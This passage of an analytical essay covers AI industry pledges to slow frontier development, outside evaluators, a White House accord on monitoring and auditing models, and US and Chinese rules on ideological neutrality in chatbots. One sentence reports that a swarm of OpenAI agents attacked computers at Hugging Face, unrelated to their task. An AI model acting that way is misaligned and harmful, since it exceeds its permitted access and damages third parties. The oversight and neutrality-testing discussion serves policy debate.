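Amodei calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real", but he believes that markets can also reward restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the table, suppose that being the only firm to keep the promise attracted staff and customers worth another 4. The 2 would become 6, which is more than the 5 from breaking it, so in the small market keeping the promise would always be the better choice. In the large market, one firm would keep the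 promise and the other would break it. That resembles what happened with the Pentagon's contracts, where Anthropic refused the terms and its competitors accepted them.

### A letter from 1,134 employees

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington*. Automated AI development means AI systems doing the work of building better ones. A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed.

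Kaplan also signed the letter, five months after defending Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. These positions are consistent, because he had argued that stopping alone was pointless and the letter calls for a way to stop together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories explicitly acknowledge that no company can realistically slow down by itself.

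The letter does not commit its signers to anything, so there is no commitment to check. They ask for the means to slow down, but do not ask for a slowdown or say what would trigger one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. The companies' support makes the letter better evidence of what they were willing to ask for in public, and weaker evidence of independent pressure from employees.

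Washington has done little to meet the request. Its new dialogue with Beijing could become a place to discuss the pace of AI development, but it does not limit that pace.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Some of the companies soon made pledges of their own. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had nothing to do with the agents' task. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

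Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step of its CEO's three-step plan. It promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check whether the company followed its stated practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk endorsed the call to pace frontier development but made no matching pledge in the remarks the article reports. He said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

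This is a sensible first step if the companies face an assurance problem, since a firm that can see its rivals being careful has less reason to rush. But it commits them to much less than pacing would, because a company could give evaluators every document they asked for and still train its next model as fast as before.

The second step faces a legal obstacle because American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, and a joint promise to slow down could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need the government's support. Two companies in the prisoner's dilemma therefore can't simply sign a contract that penalizes whoever breaks it.

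Anthropic announced on 15 October that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is roughly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what they cover. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, has much less freedom and needs approval before it publishes.

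Reuters had reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's dangers may also help a rival copy it. Critics object that the companies choose who evaluates them. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* calls the original commitment excellent but says it has not entirely held up in practice. METR's terms are still considerably stronger than a company's assurance that it has tested its own products. They will be tested most if METR wants to publish something that delays a profitable release, because Anthropic can also end the arrangement.

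### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. The signers agreed to four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical threats, and makes sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator each check that these controls work. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

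Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had doubted the need for an industry-wide slowdown, while Amodei had called for one. Both could sign the Accord because it does not require any company to slow down. None of its four layers limits what a customer may do with a model that works as intended, so a company could comply fully while selling a security agency the means to profile a city's residents. Zuckerberg, quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), presented the Accord as a start that the whole industry could agree on.

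The outside auditor is the most substantial part of the Accord. But the Accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies also choose the accountants who audit their finances, but the law sets the accounting standards and can punish an accountant who approves false figures. Under the Accord, the companies are to work out the standards among themselves. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that administration officials would not publish a testing framework they had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others.

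Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord creates no new legal duties and sets no penalty for a company that ignores it.

Two months later the signers had agreed on dates. On 3 December officials met the companies, and the White House announced that each would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. These deadlines make the Accord easier to judge than it was in September, because there is now a date by which Meta, for example, should have hired an auditor. It will be harder to find out whether the auditor is any good.

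### Whether pledges prevent laws or prepare them

Critics argue that companies make pledges to avoid something worse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf also notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The leading company may benefit from rules that slow its competitors. A president who opposes regulation can also cite a signed accord as proof that Congress need not act. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, had helped fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. The group says it wants one national framework instead of conflicting state laws, but until a national law exists, opposing a state law leaves companies bound only by their own promises.

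Defenders reply that pledges show legislators what is practical, but the federal record offers limited support for this claim. Biden's executive order of October 2023 built on the White House commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and Congress had passed nothing to replace it.

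State laws give company pledges more support. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework much like the ones companies had promised in Seoul. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not retaliate against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Anthropic supported both laws and a bill in Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A company that already publishes a framework has little to lose from such a law and gains if a careless competitor has to publish one too.

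These laws made the promise to disclose legally binding, but not the promise to stop. A company in California writes its own framework and may weaken it later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document to satisfy SB 53 and kept its better-known safety policy alongside it, so a company can make a modest promise to the state and a more ambitious one to the public. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. In the payoff table, if detection were certain, a fine of that size would reduce the reward for breaking the promise in the large market from 13 to 12.99.

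Anthropic now asks for more than either state requires. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers to publish regular risk reports and have an independent evaluator review them. Amodei has also called for a government agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model. In November he proposed legislation that would add speed limits on AI systems building their successors, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei's support for laws that would bind his company counts against the charge that he offers pledges only to prevent such laws. Karpf's worry about the leader's advantage remains, since a speed limit on everyone could preserve Anthropic's lead.

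IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the Accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress enacted the four layers and set penalties for ignoring them, the Accord would have prepared the way for regulation. If the same law also overrode state laws, companies could be required to report to their own boards but no longer be required to publish their frameworks. Amodei opposes most such preemption and wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

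## When governments define neutral AI

If Congress turned any of these pledges into law, officials would have to decide what its words meant. They could then use the norm for their own ends, even if its wording and broad support stayed the same. Few people object to AI being truthful and fair, but the American and Chinese governments have each written rules on what that means for a model's answers.

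### The American order on "woke AI"

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

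The order argues that Americans of all ages will learn from AI, so a hidden agenda could mislead them on a large scale. It gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures, among other examples. The description matches Gemini, which Google apologised for and stopped from generating pictures of people in February 2024. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market, but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda.

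There is also independent evidence of a slant. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left, and both Democrats and Republicans saw this lean.

Each agency judges compliance for itself, following guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for its usage policy, a summary of how the model was built and tested, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. It may ask for more, including results from testing the same model with opposite political requests. A vendor that refuses to correct a breach can lose the contract and be made to pay for removing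 the model. OMB also calls compliance material to payment, which could expose a vendor to triple damages under the False Claims Act, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*. The guidance exempts national security systems and lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little to scrutinise existing contracts.

### How the wording changed

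OMB restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other agencies, restored the example in its draft of a standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026). The draft also left out the exception for judgements that users can see. The draft let the government test models against undisclosed benchmarks of its own, so a vendor could fail without learning which answers caused the failure.

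Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that raised objections to a revised draft of the GSA's AI clause, including to its "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final clause, in effect since 19 October, no longer requires neutrality. Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The clause also caps what a vendor pays for removing a model at 25% of the value of the affected order, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

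The final clause still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know what that phrase meant and that it could be code for rejecting whatever officials decide is ideological (FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The executive order remains in force, so agencies still have to buy models that follow its principles.

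No agency is publicly known to have ended a contract because a model was biased. GSA ended its government-wide agreement with Anthropic in early 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026), but that followed the dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use.

### China's core socialist values

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to any generative AI service offered to the public on the mainland. Article 4 requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with obscenity and false information. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination based on race, faith and sex, and to respect privacy.

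According to the Measures, they are meant to promote the healthy development of AI while protecting national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. A Chinese official could add that every chatbot conveys some values, and that a country may prefer its own values to those of a company in California. The American order starts from a similar worry about developers' values.

The Chinese Communist Party adopted a list of twelve core socialist values in 2012. It includes democracy, freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law, so people in most countries could endorse much of it, just as they could endorse the statement that AI should respect human dignity. But the authorities decide what the values mean in practice. A draft standard on training data, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists violating these values as the first category of risk.

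A related standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), is much more precise. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks. Developers may not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or clearly meant to draw out banned content, and must answer all others. Developers must also bring answers closer to scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". Where the state has censored one side of a subject, a model that matches mainstream perception will repeat the official side.

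The internet regulator and several ministries judge compliance. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and the authorities can block foreign services that break the rules. A draft included fines of up to 100,000 yuan, according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*. The final text removed these fines but still refers to the penalties in other laws.

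In June 2025 China's internet regulator said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign against misuse. The campaign also targeted fraud and impersonation, so the total doesn't show how many cases were political. Enforcement of the technical standard is less certain. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud company and DeepSeek helped draft it, and CSET, in the introduction to its translation, doubts that the stricter parts can be enforced while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely.

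### If an opponent applied the same rule

If a Democratic president changed only "such as DEI" in Trump's order to "such as Christian nationalism", her officials would decide which answers about abortion or school prayer were dogma, and companies could lose contracts over those answers. Trump's supporters would probably call this an abuse of public money, with some justification. But they would have little reason to object to her officials applying the truth-seeking principle. The order therefore illustrates a norm both parties could accept with an example only one would choose. GSA's final clause is better, though either party could still use its phrase "unsolicited ideological content" against the other.

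The Biden administration's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directed agencies to manage AI's risks to people's rights and safety, which included checking some systems for discrimination. Trump revoked the order behind it, then called for AI free of "engineered social agendas". His administration treated as ideology what Democrats had treated as civil rights. Trump's own order drew objections in turn. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls its implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

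Inside China, no opponent of the Communist Party could apply the rule, because the constitution has described the party's leadership as the defining feature of Chinese socialism since 2018. A rival party therefore can't take office and interpret the twelve values differently. China's position is more consistent between countries. Beijing holds that each state may govern the internet on its own territory, so it could accept a French law requiring chatbots in France to uphold French republican values. The Chinese rule is therefore reciprocal between governments but not between citizens.

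American vendors can still sell other models to everyone except the government, and voters can replace the officials who define neutrality. These are large differences from China, but they don't make the definition neutral. GSA's clause also requires vendors to disclose whether they have altered a model at a foreign government's request, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. A European ministry could reasonably ask the same vendors what they had altered for Washington.

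### How far neutrality can be measured

In November 2025, when some officials were already accusing Anthropic of building woke AI, the company published a test of political even-handedness. The test gave six models 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A typical pair consists of a request to argue that the Democrats' approach to health care is better and a matching request for the Republicans' approach. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other fails the pair.

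Anthropic used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the two sides evenly in 97% of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. To check the grader, Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two agreed 92% of the time. Human graders agreed with one another 85% of the time. Companies have since replaced all these models, but the method is still useful, and OMB's guidance mentions this kind of test.

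A model with a high score can still favour one party or give one-sided answers. Two models could each fail 5% of pairs, even if one model's failures favoured both parties equally and the other's all favoured Democrats. A model can also pass by writing an equally one-sided essay for each party. Anthropic separately scored whether answers acknowledged opposing views, which Claude Opus 4.1 did in 46% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. Two AI graders trained on similar text may also share a bias that neither can detect.

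Choosing the pairs is a political judgement. A test built around Democrats and Republicans doesn't show how a model treats socialists or libertarians, and the midpoint of the American argument over health care would be well to the right in Sweden. Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. If one prompt asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and the other for evidence that they don't, a truthful model has to treat them differently. Trump's order doesn't explain which of its two principles should prevail when they conflict in this way.

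Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no AI model can be completely neutral, because the training data, the developers' choices and the users' own views all reflect a perspective. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to get closer to it. For instance, a model can decline to answer, set out several reasonable views, or disclose its slant. A society can also have many models with different slants. Each method has a drawback. Refusing every question about abortion treats both sides alike but helps nobody, and setting out several views can make a fringe claim look respectable.

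China's 90% threshold is easier to apply because the authorities supply the list of wrong answers, but it measures only compliance with that list. Paired tests can support a modest rule that models should treat comparable requests alike, but they can't show that a model is free of ideology. An agency that terminated a contract for ideological bias would therefore be relying on its own political judgement.

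### Were Anthropic's limits ideological?

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth barred the Pentagon from using models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful. The same paragraph required it to use models without usage policies that limit lawful military work. GSA's March draft likewise required neutral answers and barred models from refusing a task because of a vendor's discretionary policies. When Anthropic kept its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, Trump called the company "woke", and Hegseth accused it of placing "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives".

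The limits don't fit the definition in Trump's own order, which concerns judgements that developers build into a model's answers. Anthropic stated its limits openly in a contract, and they govern how the customer uses the model. They would also have stopped a Democratic administration from profiling gun owners. In the House, more Republicans than Democrats voted for the 2024 bill on purchased data, which addressed part of the same worry about surveillance. On Anthropic's own test, Claude was about as even-handed as Grok, which Elon Musk has promoted as an alternative to woke AI.

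The charge fits the company somewhat better. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group backing candidates who favour AI regulation, and some of its founders have had ties to effective altruism, a movement that Hegseth mocked in his post. A defender of the Pentagon can also point out that the view that a private company may limit what an elected government does in war is political. But the "all lawful uses" clause also rests on a political view, that elected officials should decide alone. If any contested view about state power counts as ideology, both sides have one, and the label is no reason to prefer either.

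### Four ways to distort a norm

A government can take over a norm by controlling its definition. It keeps a popular word and decides what the word covers, so that critics appear to oppose the value itself. China's list of values includes freedom and democracy, and a person who objects to how the authorities apply the list can be accused of opposing both. This fits Mouffe's view that every claim to neutrality hides a political decision.

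A sponsor can also enforce the definition selectively without changing it. About two weeks before Trump signed his order, Grok posted praise of Hitler on X. The order's examples of bias all come from models that leaned left, and it doesn't mention Grok. Public Citizen and other groups asked OMB to keep Grok out of federal offices, but in September 2025 GSA agreed to offer it to agencies for 42 cents each. The neutrality terms were not yet in contracts, and xAI had apologised and changed Grok's instructions, so officials were not overlooking a breach. But vendors could reasonably conclude that one kind of bias worried the government more than another. States give a similar impression when they publicly condemn their rivals but not their friends.

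Relabelling a rule as partisan leads people to judge it by whose side it is on instead of what it forbids. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students welfare plans and told them which party supported each one. Liberal students backed a harsh plan if they thought Democrats did, and conservative students backed a generous one if they thought Republicans did. Most denied that the party had influenced them. Trump's attack on Anthropic could have the same effect on a Republican who dislikes government surveillance but now hears that a limit on it is woke.

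Someone can also claim credit for a norm without taking on the burden of following it. A vendor could meet OMB's minimum requirements by handing over documents it already publishes, then advertise that its model follows the Unbiased AI Principles. Someone can also gain similar credit by appearing publicly with a pope.

Scholars call the corporate version ethics washing. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), Ben Wagner argues that companies and governments turn to ethics when they want an alternative to binding rules. As a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger worked on a list of "red lines" that included autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. In *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019), he wrote that other members, many of them from industry, had the term "red lines" removed from the group's ethics guidelines and the prohibitions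 softened into "critical concerns".

Elettra Bietti warns against the opposite error in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). Critics who dismiss all talk of ethics as public relations can no longer explain what is wrong with a company's conduct. The accusation is also easy to make, because anyone who dislikes a limit can call it a pose, as Michael did with Anthropic, without showing that the limit is wrong.

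### Safeguards against capture

The simplest safeguard is to have political opponents apply the rule before it takes effect. GSA could ask Democratic and Republican reviewers to write the test questions together and grade the answers without knowing which party each answer favoured. Questions they couldn't agree on would be left out. This would limit the rule to obvious unfairness, such as the three paragraphs and the bullet points, but those are the cases a paired test can judge. The safeguard works less well on a sponsor who never expects to lose power, so it would do little in China.

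Wagner's proposals include independent oversight and published reasons for each decision. American contractors can already seek independent review of a termination from a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. A judge can't decide whether a model is neutral any better than an agency can, but she can check whether the agency applied the same test to other vendors.

She would need to see the test and the results to do that. GSA has a fair reason to keep its current questions secret, since companies could train their models to pass them. But it could publish old questions after replacing them, release every vendor's scores, and explain each suspension in writing. The October clause requires none of this. It lets the government stop using a model at any time, and an agency that did so because it disliked the model's answers on immigration would not have to admit it.
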